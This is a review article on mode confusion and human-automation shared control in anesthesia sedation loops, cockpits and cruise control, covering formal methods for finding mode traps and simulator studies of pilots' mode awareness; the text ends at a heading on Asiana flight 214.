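# Mode Confusion and Shared Control Between Human Experts and AI in Time-Critical Settings

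## Basic ideas of modes, shared control and closed loops

Mode confusion is a false belief about which operating state an automated machine is in, what it does in that state, or which state it will enter next. Researchers first encountered the problem in computers and airliner cockpits, and it also arises with machines that infuse anesthetic drugs and run ventilators. In each setting, a trained person and an automatic controller act on the same process, and control may have to pass between them within seconds.

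In intensive care, for example, a computer can keep a patient asleep after heart surgery by adjusting the flow of the sedative propofol. It bases each adjustment on the Bispectral Index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. A wide-awake person scores close to 100, and the usual target range is 40 to 60. Noise can obscure the brain signal. In the system that Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018) describe in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, the computer stopped adjusting the dose when signal quality fell below 50%, held the propofol at its most recent estimated concentration in the brain, and sounded an alarm for the nurse. Automatic control resumed by itself once the signal recovered.

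A nurse who comes to the bed in the meantime sees the pump running as before, but it no longer responds to the patient. If the patient starts to wake, the dose will stay the same until the nurse changes it, and a nurse who thinks the computer is still tracking the brain signal will wait for a correction that the computer won't make. This confusion is hypothetical, since Neckebroek and colleagues set out to measure how accurately each method held BIS, but there was opportunity for it. With one of their two computer methods, automatic control was active for 93% of a case that lasted 339 minutes on average, which leaves roughly 24 minutes per patient without it. With the other method, it was active for 99% of the case.

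### The parts of a control loop

In closed-loop control, a machine measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts its own output. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides such medical devices into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator; the patient completes the loop. For sedation, a clinician sets the target, say a BIS of 50. The monitor is the sensor, the computer runs the algorithm, and the pump is the actuator. The drug changes the patient's brain activity, the monitor detects the change, and the cycle repeats. An autopilot holding 10,000 feet has the same structure, with an altimeter as its sensor and the aircraft's control surfaces as its actuators. Disturbances such as a surgeon's incision or a gust of wind repeatedly push the measured quantity away from the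 target.

A closed-loop algorithm can be very simple. The trial report *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* describes a system that collected a BIS value every 5 seconds and averaged the values over 3 minutes. Each band of average BIS had its own propofol target. If BIS stayed outside 45 to 55 for a set time, usually 3 minutes, the system shifted the targets assigned to the bands. Averaging keeps a brief burst of noise from changing the dose, but it also slows the response to a real change.

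A more general recipe, which *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* applies to anesthetic drugs, is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Its textbook form is

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the infusion rate and *e* is the error, the measured BIS minus the target. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. Neckebroek and colleagues object that a PID controller cannot anticipate the patient's response, so stability might become a problem. Drugs take time to act, and a controller that keeps adding propofol before the last increase has reached the brain will overshoot.

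A loop also controls only what its sensor measures, which is often a stand-in for what the clinician cares about. FDA gives the example of oxygen delivery to newborns, where the goal is a certain oxygen saturation in arterial blood but the device has to rely on a light sensor on the skin. BIS has the same weakness, because muscle relaxants, patient movement and electrical interference from surgical cautery can disturb the brain signal it relies on. A loop can therefore keep BIS on target while the patient is too deeply or too lightly anesthetized.

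Sources use "open loop" and "closed loop" differently. *Enhanced SynPID* uses "open loop" for anesthesia in which the clinician decides on the doses. Neckebroek and colleagues also call the clinician's own cycle of watching and adjusting a closed loop, with a human as the controller. In the more usual sense, a loop is closed when the machine makes the adjustments and opens when the machine stops, whether or not a person steps in.

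### Modes, and what can go wrong with them

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Caps Lock is an everyday example. The sedation system had at least two modes, one in which the dose followed BIS and one in which it stayed constant. The second was a fallback mode, which a controller enters when it can no longer control safely.

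A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in a different mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they look almost identical on that display. A pilot who enters an angle while the display is set to vertical speed makes a mode error. So does a pilot who aborts a takeoff and pulls back the throttles without first disconnecting the automatic system that controls them.

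Mode confusion is the false belief that may lie behind such an error, but it can exist without one. The nurse who wrongly thinks the loop is closed has not yet made an error, and if the patient stays stable, the confusion may never be discovered. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the machine is in, what it does in that mode and what will make it change modes. The last part is easy to overlook. A nurse who knows that the pump is holding a constant dose, but not that the computer will take over again when the signal returns, has only partial mode awareness.

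An automation surprise is machine behavior that the operator did not expect, whether or not a mode error caused it. Some of the pilots Sarter and Woods observed in a simulator entered a new flight path target, never activated a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Surprises can also happen to operators with perfect mode awareness. An anesthesiologist may know that the loop is closed and still be surprised when the surgeon's cautery disturbs the brain signal and causes the dose to rise.

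### From text editors to machines that change mode themselves

Psychologists described mode errors in the early 1980s, mostly in simple devices such as word processors. In the text editor vi, pressing the "x" key types an x in one mode and deletes a character in another. Such errors were fairly easy to avoid or correct because the machine changed mode only when the user did something, the user set the pace, and the mistake usually showed on the screen at once.

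Sarter and Woods argued in 1993 that this picture no longer fitted the machines in cockpits and operating rooms. Their main example was the flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff through landing. It offered at least five ways of changing altitude, each with its own behavior. More important, it could make an indirect mode change, one without a direct command from the operator at that moment. It might do this when the aircraft reached a preprogrammed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. Pilots follow such changes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on the main display that names the active autopilot modes and the armed ones, which will engage when some condition is met.

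Machines that run for long stretches and change mode on their own made a new kind of mode error possible. A word processor user had to press a key for anything to go wrong, but the operator of such a machine can get into trouble by doing nothing, and the consequences may take a long time to appear. Mode awareness, which used to mean mostly remembering one's own last command, now also includes anticipating what the machine will do.

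### Supervisory, traded and shared control

In supervisory control, the machine acts while the human sets targets, monitors and intervenes. Automated delivery of inhaled anesthetics, now available in the United States, works this way. In an interview for TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, the anesthesiologist Shahid Ali said the clinician sets an age-adjusted dose target, and the machine then adjusts the vapor concentration and gas flow. The automation disengages when parameters become unsafe.

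In traded control, either the human or the machine controls a function at any one time. A transfer in either direction is a handover, and a handover from machine to human is a takeover. In shared control, in the narrow sense, both act on the same function at the same time. The distinction goes back to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) illustrates it with a car. If the steering wheel applies a guiding force while the driver also steers, the two share control of the steering. If adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead, the driver has traded control of speed to the car. Both can happen at once, so the terms describe control of a function, not of a whole vehicle or anesthetic. An anesthesiologist who gives a painkiller by hand while a computer controls the propofol is not sharing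 control of the propofol, even though the two drugs strengthen each other's effect.

Supervisory and traded control overlap. De Winter and colleagues treat supervision as what the human does during the machine's turn in control. They also rightly object that authors, even human factors experts, use "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human has a vital role. By their stricter standard, a warning or a recommended dose is not shared control, because the human still makes the decision and carries it out alone. A computer that stabilizes an otherwise unflyable military jet doesn't count either, because the pilot could not do that task.

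The loose usage obscures a practical difference between shared and traded control. A driver whose hands are on a shared steering wheel continuously feels what the machine is doing. Someone supervising a traded function has to notice a problem and then get back into the task. Which arrangement is better depends on the setting and is disputed. Control authority, the power to determine the final command and override the other party, is a separate question. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency overrides the driver, at least briefly.

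### Bainbridge's argument about what automation leaves to people

Traded control assumes that the human can take over when needed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this assumption is weak, writing mainly about process industries such as power and chemical plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including handling abnormal situations. A takeover therefore tends to come when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average. But skills fade without use, and after months of watching a machine do the work, a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced.

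Knowledge of the current situation also suffers. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over at once gets no such period. The important quantity is the time budget, the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

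Human monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happened. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Forty years later, FDA made nearly the same point about patients, noting that a device that keeps a vital sign steady with ever larger doses may keep the monitor's alarm from sounding, and the clinician may miss the patient's deterioration.

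*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review using case studies, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The claim that skills fade has less direct support than its fame suggests. De Winter and colleagues point out that experimental evidence is scarce, probably because it is hard to arrange a proper test, in which one group would have to agree to do without the automation for a long time while another kept using it. Older laboratory results are mixed. In a 1958 experiment, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years did worse in their first 15 minutes than at the end of practice. Other studies found that people retained tracking skill rather well and forgot step-by-step procedures more readily. If that carries over to cockpits and operating rooms, people may forget the steps for disconnecting the machine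 sooner than they lose the feel for controlling the process by hand.

Some of the advertised benefits of automation would make this weakness matter more. *Enhanced SynPID* lists as an advantage of closed-loop anesthesia that one anesthetist could supervise several operations at once from a control room. That anesthetist would have less recent practice and know less about each patient than a colleague at the bedside.

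### Fixed algorithms and learned models

"AI" in these settings covers two kinds of controller. In a fixed control algorithm, people write the rules, such as the PID equation or a table that assigns a propofol target to each band of BIS. Such an algorithm can still adapt to each patient. One of the methods that Neckebroek and colleagues tested continuously re-estimated each patient's sensitivity to propofol, using an equation that its designers had chosen in advance. A learned model gets its rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high score in a simulator or on past patient records.

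This difference matters for mode confusion because designers can list a fixed controller's modes and display their names on a screen. A learned policy may behave quite differently from one situation to the next without entering any named mode, so it is less clear what a display should show. Regulators have not settled much on this either. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, but says its guidance is not meant to make specific recommendations on machine learning.

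Most of the trial evidence comes from fixed algorithms. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports on a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients that compared automated anesthetic delivery with manual adjustment. Learned controllers have no comparable trial evidence. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* summarizes five studies in its main table, four of them in simulation. The fifth took place in a clinical setting, but its model predicted BIS. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds the same lack of evidence across medicine, a field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence", and warns that a policy's good score on historical data is no evidence that it will improve care.

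Trials of learned models have begun. In *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Shenzhen United Scheme Technology plans to randomize 164 fairly healthy adults having procedures of under an hour to anesthesia by a trained model or by experienced anesthesiologists. The trial's registry entry lists it as enrolling. The model in *AI Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia* has a smaller role because it displays dosing recommendations and the anesthesiologist still closes the loop.

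## How an operator loses track of a machine's mode

Engineers usually describe a machine with modes as a finite-state machine, which lists the states, the transitions between them, and the event that triggers each transition. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) point out in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* that a complex machine has several subsystems with their own modes, and that the machine's full status is the combination of those modes. Each subsystem can be in only one of its modes at a time, so five subsystems with four modes each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, although the design may make many of these impossible to reach.

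The classic work on mode confusion concerns fixed controllers such as autopilots and cruise controls.

### The operator's smaller model

An operator also has a mental model of the machine, which has fewer states than the machine itself. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, points out that a mental model should leave out whatever the operator doesn't need in order to run the system. An omission does harm only if it hides a difference the operator needs to know about.

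Suppose the two models start in the same state. An event, such as a sensor dropping out or an aircraft nearing its target altitude, then moves the machine to a new state. If the operator doesn't notice the event, or doesn't know that it triggers a transition, the operator's mental model stays in the old state. Any error comes later, when the operator next presses a button or waits for the machine to act.

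An operator's model of the machine can also become wrong when the operator's attention shifts but the machine's mode stays the same. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. Then the phone rings, the viewer's attention switches to the television, and the viewer presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and mute works only in TV mode.

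Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three sources. First, a pilot whose autopilot is climbing toward 5,000 feet may misidentify the current mode and believe that the aircraft is holding its altitude. This is the only one of the three problems that a clearer mode label fixes. Second, the pilot may know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does. In the autopilot that Rushby analyzes, a climb in vertical speed mode continues indefinitely unless the pilot has also armed a separate capture function, and a pilot who doesn't know this will expect the climb to end at 5,000 feet. Third, the pilot may fail to predict the next mode, and so not expect the autopilot to start leveling off by itself shortly before the target altitude.

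### What makes the mode change

Some mode changes follow directly from what the operator does, such as pressing a mode button. Indirect mode changes start with the environment, as when the car ahead stops, or with the machine's own limits, as when the sedation computer lost a usable brain signal. The operator does not trigger these changes, so to notice one they have to predict it or happen to be looking at the right display.

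An operator's own input can also have an unexpected effect, because what it does depends on the machine's state. Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter a mode called OPEN DESCENT on one airliner. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by pitching the nose up or down, without applying any altitude limits programmed earlier. A pilot can enter it by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, by pulling the speed knob while a mode called EXPEDITE is active, or by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target. In the last case, a pilot who means only to change the target altitude also changes the mode, an effect that contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore. This transition depends on both the pilot's input and the aircraft's position, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

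An armed autopilot mode engages only when some condition is met. In Rushby's description of the MD-88 airliner, a pilot might climb in vertical speed mode with altitude capture armed. Near the target altitude, the autopilot enters a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and at the same moment disarms the capture function. When the aircraft reaches that altitude, the autopilot changes to altitude hold. One button press has produced two later mode changes, and the pilot has to keep track of what is active, what is armed and what will trigger the next change.

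### The cruise control that came back

Andre and Degani report that Degani was driving on a highway one rainy night in slow traffic and set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, which overrode the cruise control, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still on, and nothing in the car showed it. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection. He took his foot off the gas to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the unexpected jolt made him lose control as the car sped into the intersection, where there were no other cars.

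Andre and Degani divide speed control into five levels, each a combination of what the cruise control and the driver are doing. The last column below follows from their account of the transitions.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | With the foot off the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed | Car slows |
| 2 | On | Controls speed | Car slows |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls speed | Car slows |
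| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides with the gas pedal | Car slows to the stored speed, then level 5 begins |
| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle | Car holds the stored speed |

Pressing the set-speed button at level 2 stores the current speed and moves the system directly to level 5. Pressing the gas pedal moves it from level 5 to level 4, and pressing the brake moves it to level 3, from which the "resume" button returns it to level 5. Switching the system off moves it to level 1 from any level. The driver makes all of these changes by hand or foot. The only automatic change is from level 4 back to level 5, when the car's speed falls to the stored speed.

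A driver can confuse levels 2 and 4. At both, the driver controls the speed with the gas pedal, and the cruise control's switches are in the same position. If the driver lifts the foot, the car at level 2 keeps slowing, while the car at level 4 slows to 40 and the cruise control holds it there. The driver cannot tell from the controls alone which will happen. Andre and Degani stress that even a driver who has memorized the whole table cannot tell, because applying the rules requires knowing the current state.

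Andre and Degani deliberately make the strict assumption that the driver remembers nothing about earlier transitions, because they think drivers should be able to get this information from the display instead of having to remember it. A driver who remembered setting the cruise control would not have been surprised, but ten miles at 60 miles per hour takes ten minutes, which is plenty of time to forget a button press. A nurse who comes on shift and finds a machine already running has no memory of its earlier transitions.

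The incident is a single anecdote from a researcher who studies such incidents, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since anyone can check the table. The car stayed at level 4 for ten miles, and in that time the driver went from believing the system was engaged to believing it was off, although there was no event that the driver could have missed. An account of mode confusion therefore has to include forgetting as well as missed events.

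### Looking for traps before anyone uses the machine

A person can work through a small table like this one by hand, but an autopilot has too many combinations for that. Formal analysis automates the search for two kinds of flaw.

One is a display that shows too little. Let *d(s)* be what the operator can see in state *s*, *δ(s, e)* the state that follows when event *e* occurs, and *b* the behavior that matters to the operator. There is a trap if the machine can reach two states *s₁* and *s₂* for which

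$$d(s_1) = d(s_2) \quad\text{but}\quad b(\delta(s_1,e)) \neq b(\delta(s_2,e))$$

In the cruise control, *s₁* is level 2, *s₂* is level 4, and *e* is the moment the car slows to 40 with the driver's foot off the gas.

The other flaw is a mismatch between the machine and what the operator believes about it. The analyst models both as state machines, starts them together, applies every possible event to the pair, and looks for reachable combinations in which the two disagree. For the cruise control, a user model might have two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". Five machine states and two user states give ten pairs, and the dangerous one combines level 5 with "I control the speed". If the search reaches that pair, designers can examine the sequence of events that led to it.

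Degani and Michael Heymann developed a general method along these lines. According to Byrnes and Sturton's *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, the method formalizes the system design together with a human model and searches for cases in which the machine's state differs from the state the person perceives in a way that may be unsafe. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann's finding that pilots using an autopilot then in service could not accurately predict the consequences of certain actions.

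Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports the steps leading to any state that breaks a given rule. His test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, armed altitude capture and climbed at about 2,000 feet per minute. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered its capture mode and disarmed the capture function, as designed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with altitude capture no longer armed to end the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500.

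The captain's explanation was wrong. The function had armed, but the autopilot then disarmed it. The only sign was that the flight mode annunciator's window for armed modes went blank, and nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the active pitch mode and whether capture was armed. For the pilot he assumed a simple belief: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model checker Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") then tried the possible events in different orders and found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time:

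| Event | Active mode | Capture armed? | Does the pilot expect the climb to end? | Will it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears target altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The two models already differ in the third row, where the autopilot has disarmed a function that the pilot believes is still armed. The difference is harmless at that point because capture mode will level the aircraft off anyway, but one more ordinary action would make it matter.

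Rediscovering a known incident is a weak test, because Rushby already knew about the incident when he chose the pilot's beliefs. His attempts to repair the design are better evidence. Leveson and Palmer had found the same problem by examining a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude, but cautioned that the change might have side effects. When Rushby added the change to his model, Murφ immediately found that a pilot who selected altitude hold during the climb would now disarm capture without knowing it. He changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended capture. The next run showed that if a pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture after the aircraft had begun to level off, this would disarm capture, but the aircraft would keep leveling off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage,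 the search covered all seven reachable states without finding a mismatch.

Rushby then added forgetting, using a rule that could flip the modeled pilot's belief at any moment, much as Degani's had flipped on the highway. Murφ found numerous mismatches. When Rushby added a light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action, the pilot's actions no longer led to surprises. This shows that the light carries enough information, but it doesn't test whether real pilots would look at it every time. Rushby also says he doesn't know whether his model matches the real MD-88 autopilot, so his results support the method but are not findings about that aircraft.

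Byrnes and Sturton applied model checking to a larger example, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps either a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. Their model of the standard has seven modes. They wrote logical rules against four known design flaws and had the software list every violation. The rule against indirect mode changes, for example, requires the mode to stay the same if the driver does nothing. Another rule, close to the display condition above, requires that the same mode, driver input, surroundings and visible information always lead to the same next mode.

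They found 116 violations, 24 of them indirect mode changes. In one case, a car stopped behind another in a mode called Hold switches after a set time to Standby, in which it no longer follows the car ahead. A driver who thinks it is still in Hold will do nothing when traffic moves off, expecting the car to follow. Many other violations come from gaps in the standard. For instance, it doesn't specify what should happen if the driver presses "cancel" just as the car in front slows down, so one manufacturer's car may go to Standby and another's may start following. Even if each car behaves consistently, a driver who switches between them would be at risk.

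Byrnes and Sturton simulated a confused driver who takes the wrong action and corrects it 1.5 seconds later. They rated a violation as potentially dangerous if, from some starting conditions, the confused driver crashed and a driver who knew the mode did not. 62 of the 116 violations met this criterion, including 18 of the 24 indirect mode changes. The simulated cars started only 4.5 meters apart, about one car length, at speeds of up to 40 meters per second. The ratings therefore identify where confusion could cause a crash in very tight traffic, but do not estimate how often it would.

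### What the method needs, and where it runs out

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification can prove that "an appropriately scaled model of a system" does or does not have some property. Scaling the model takes judgment. Altitude, speed and drug concentration vary continuously, but an exhaustive search like Murφ's requires a finite number of states, so the analyst replaces the continuous values with a few categories. Rushby's model replaces altitudes with the events "near the target" and "arrived". He argues that this is enough because the aim is to find mode confusions, not to prove that none exist. A similar model of the sedation computer could have states for good and poor signal quality, and could show that a nurse might wrongly believe the loop is closed. Because it would not represent the drug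 or the patient, it could not show that the closed loop responds too slowly.

The user model is the weaker half of Rushby's approach because nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby argues that this isn't necessary, since a design that violates plausible expectations, such as those in the training material, should be re-examined whoever is flying. He concedes that his approach leaves out much of human thinking, including the difficulty of recalling the right model and excessive demands on attention. Simulator tests with real pilots capture more of these factors but cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events, so he recommends using both methods.

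In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke derived the user model for an autonomous wheelchair named Rolland from a user interview and reconstructed the machine's rules from its program code. Under his strict definition, mode confusion occurs when the machine, as the user perceives it, can behave in a way that the user's mental model does not allow. A model from an interview is closer to a real person than one from a manual, but it describes only the person interviewed.

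Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, derived their driver model from a psychological simulation of a driver following another car. A learning algorithm fed the simulated driver sequences of distances to the car ahead, recorded the responses, and built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions that approximately reproduced them. They say an exact copy is infeasible because no finite-state machine can do everything the simulation can. They then used the model to design a controller that accepts the driver's choice of acceleration, issues a hint or brakes, depending on the danger. Their safety guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the model does. The analysis could not reveal mode confusion, because the controller switches among its three modes by itself and the driver model responds to distances but does not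 represent the driver's beliefs about which mode is active.

Richer models of the mind are not ready for this use. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three toy models into state machines by hand, including one of a person who eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty. They had not yet run an automated check, and to make the translation work they left out randomness in memory retrieval, which a model of a forgetful operator would need.

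Learned controllers make the machine's half of the comparison difficult too. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that a trained recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, is technically already a finite-state machine because computers store numbers with limited precision.

 

That is little help in practice, because thirty 16-bit numbers can take 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations, none of them labeled. Researchers therefore try to extract a smaller machine that behaves in nearly the same way. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes doing this from more than a million recorded steps of a trained policy. One of its two methods caps the controller's size at 3, or at 10 for the larger problems. A proof about the smaller machine does not automatically hold for the network, and *Differentiable Exact Learning*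 (2026) states that its own equivalence proofs carry over to the neural controllers only under additional conditions. An extracted state would also have to mean something to an anesthesiologist to be useful on a monitor.

A designer could instead put the learned policy inside a fixed supervisor with a few named modes, such as "policy in control", "dose limit reached" and "manual". Formal analysis could then check the mode transitions and the display that shows them for places where a clinician would misidentify the current mode or fail to predict the next one. The policy's behavior while in control, the second of Degani's three sources, would remain as hard to describe as before.

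## What studies and accidents show about pilots' mode awareness

Formal analysis can show that an autopilot could mislead a pilot, but researchers have to observe pilots to find out whether it does. Aviation has the best record of such observations. Pilots are trained experts, so their mistakes are hard to dismiss as beginners' errors. An airliner's recorders store its modes, speed and thrust along with what the crew said, timed to a fraction of a second. In a simulator, researchers can also put twenty pilots through the same rare event. This evidence all concerns autopilots and autothrottles (systems that set engine thrust automatically) that follow fixed rules, not learned controllers.

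### What pilots knew about the flight management system

In a survey by Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods started by putting the same two statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asking them to describe specific surprises. They received 135 replies. The reported problems included 28 mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the autopilot had left vertical speed mode because the climb or descent was too steep for a safe speed.

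The largest number of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer flies a climb or descent that the pilots have programmed, and 38 of those were about its logic and calculations. One crew had leveled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

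Sarter and Woods then designed a test around such problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer, with an instructor as the second pilot. Fourteen had airline experience with highly automated cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern, but they did badly in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the levers toward takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. When the experimenters asked specifically about it, three of the sixteen realized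 what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

Only five pilots could predict both labels that the flight mode annunciator shows for the autothrottle during takeoff. Seven knew no way to leave approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway, and another seven suggested a mixture of correct and incorrect methods. When the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent, its indicator vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the change, although they were looking at that display.

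The figure of 16 out of 20 comes from answers to a question. Nobody actually aborted a takeoff, and a pilot with a hand on the levers might well feel them move. But experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge too, and did clearly better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. They were also less likely to forget to engage a mode after entering a new target, which two of the 14 did at least once, compared with five of the six trainees. The pilots didn't always know where their gaps were. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can't report such gaps in a survey, so surveys probably understate the problem.

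The two researchers then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation is more autonomous. They collected reports of surprises from its pilots and ran a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred but differed in kind, with more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the automation was doing something undesirable. This is probably because the A320's subsystems do more by themselves and affect one another more.

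### Looking at a display and understanding it

Asking pilots what they know doesn't show what they notice while flying. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment to test what they notice, which Mumaw, a Boeing researcher, designed with Sarter, Christopher Wickens and colleagues at NASA. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system tracked their eyes. The scenario forced them to leave and re-enter automatic modes several times. At three points, the experimenters also changed the text on the annunciator to a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice.

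The team's main results, published in 2007, showed that pilots watched basic flight parameters such as speed and altitude far more than the mode annunciations. Pilots frequently didn't verify that the mode they selected had engaged, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they read an annunciation but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's behavior.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) cites Boeing research by Mumaw and colleagues, which found that pilots usually spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the annunciator. That figure alone is weak evidence of poor monitoring, because a label of a few letters takes little time to read, while speed and altitude change constantly. Stronger evidence comes from Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), who found that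 pilots fail to detect 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around each new mode. They also noted that a typical airliner may have about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

Two pilots should catch more mode changes than one. If each missed 35% of changes independently, both would miss only about 12% (0.35 × 0.35), but their misses are probably not independent, because a busy moment usually occupies both pilots. There is little direct evidence either way. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that researchers have mostly studied individuals in the flying role and largely neglected the monitoring pilot. In both simulator experiments above, the second pilot was in effect part of the research team.

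Mumaw and Billman explain in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot may fixate on an indication without becoming aware of what it shows, or may know something without having looked at its indicator. The second case is fairly common in a cockpit, because a pilot who presses a button and sees the thrust levers move and the nose drop has good reason to think that the right mode engaged. They add that pilots generally look at an instrument with a strong expectation of what they will see. This helps them read it faster and spot a value that doesn't fit, provided that the expectation is right.

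A NASA experiment gives an example of looking without noticing. In *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness of Aircraft System*, Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues had 13 airline crews fly 180 simulated flights in a cockpit modeled on the Boeing 787. In some flights, the autothrottle disconnected silently and the speed began to fall. An experimental display put white X marks around the speed scale whenever the automation stopped controlling speed. In one flight, the crew took 49 seconds to acknowledge the problem, and the aircraft slowed from 225 to 200 knots. The pilot flying spent 23 of those seconds looking out of the window, 16 on other displays and 10 on the main display, never for more than about three seconds at a time. The pilot's gaze landed on the X marks, and Daniels and colleagues conclude that either the training for the experiment was inadequate or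 the pilot saw the marks without mentally processing them. They present this flight as an example, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

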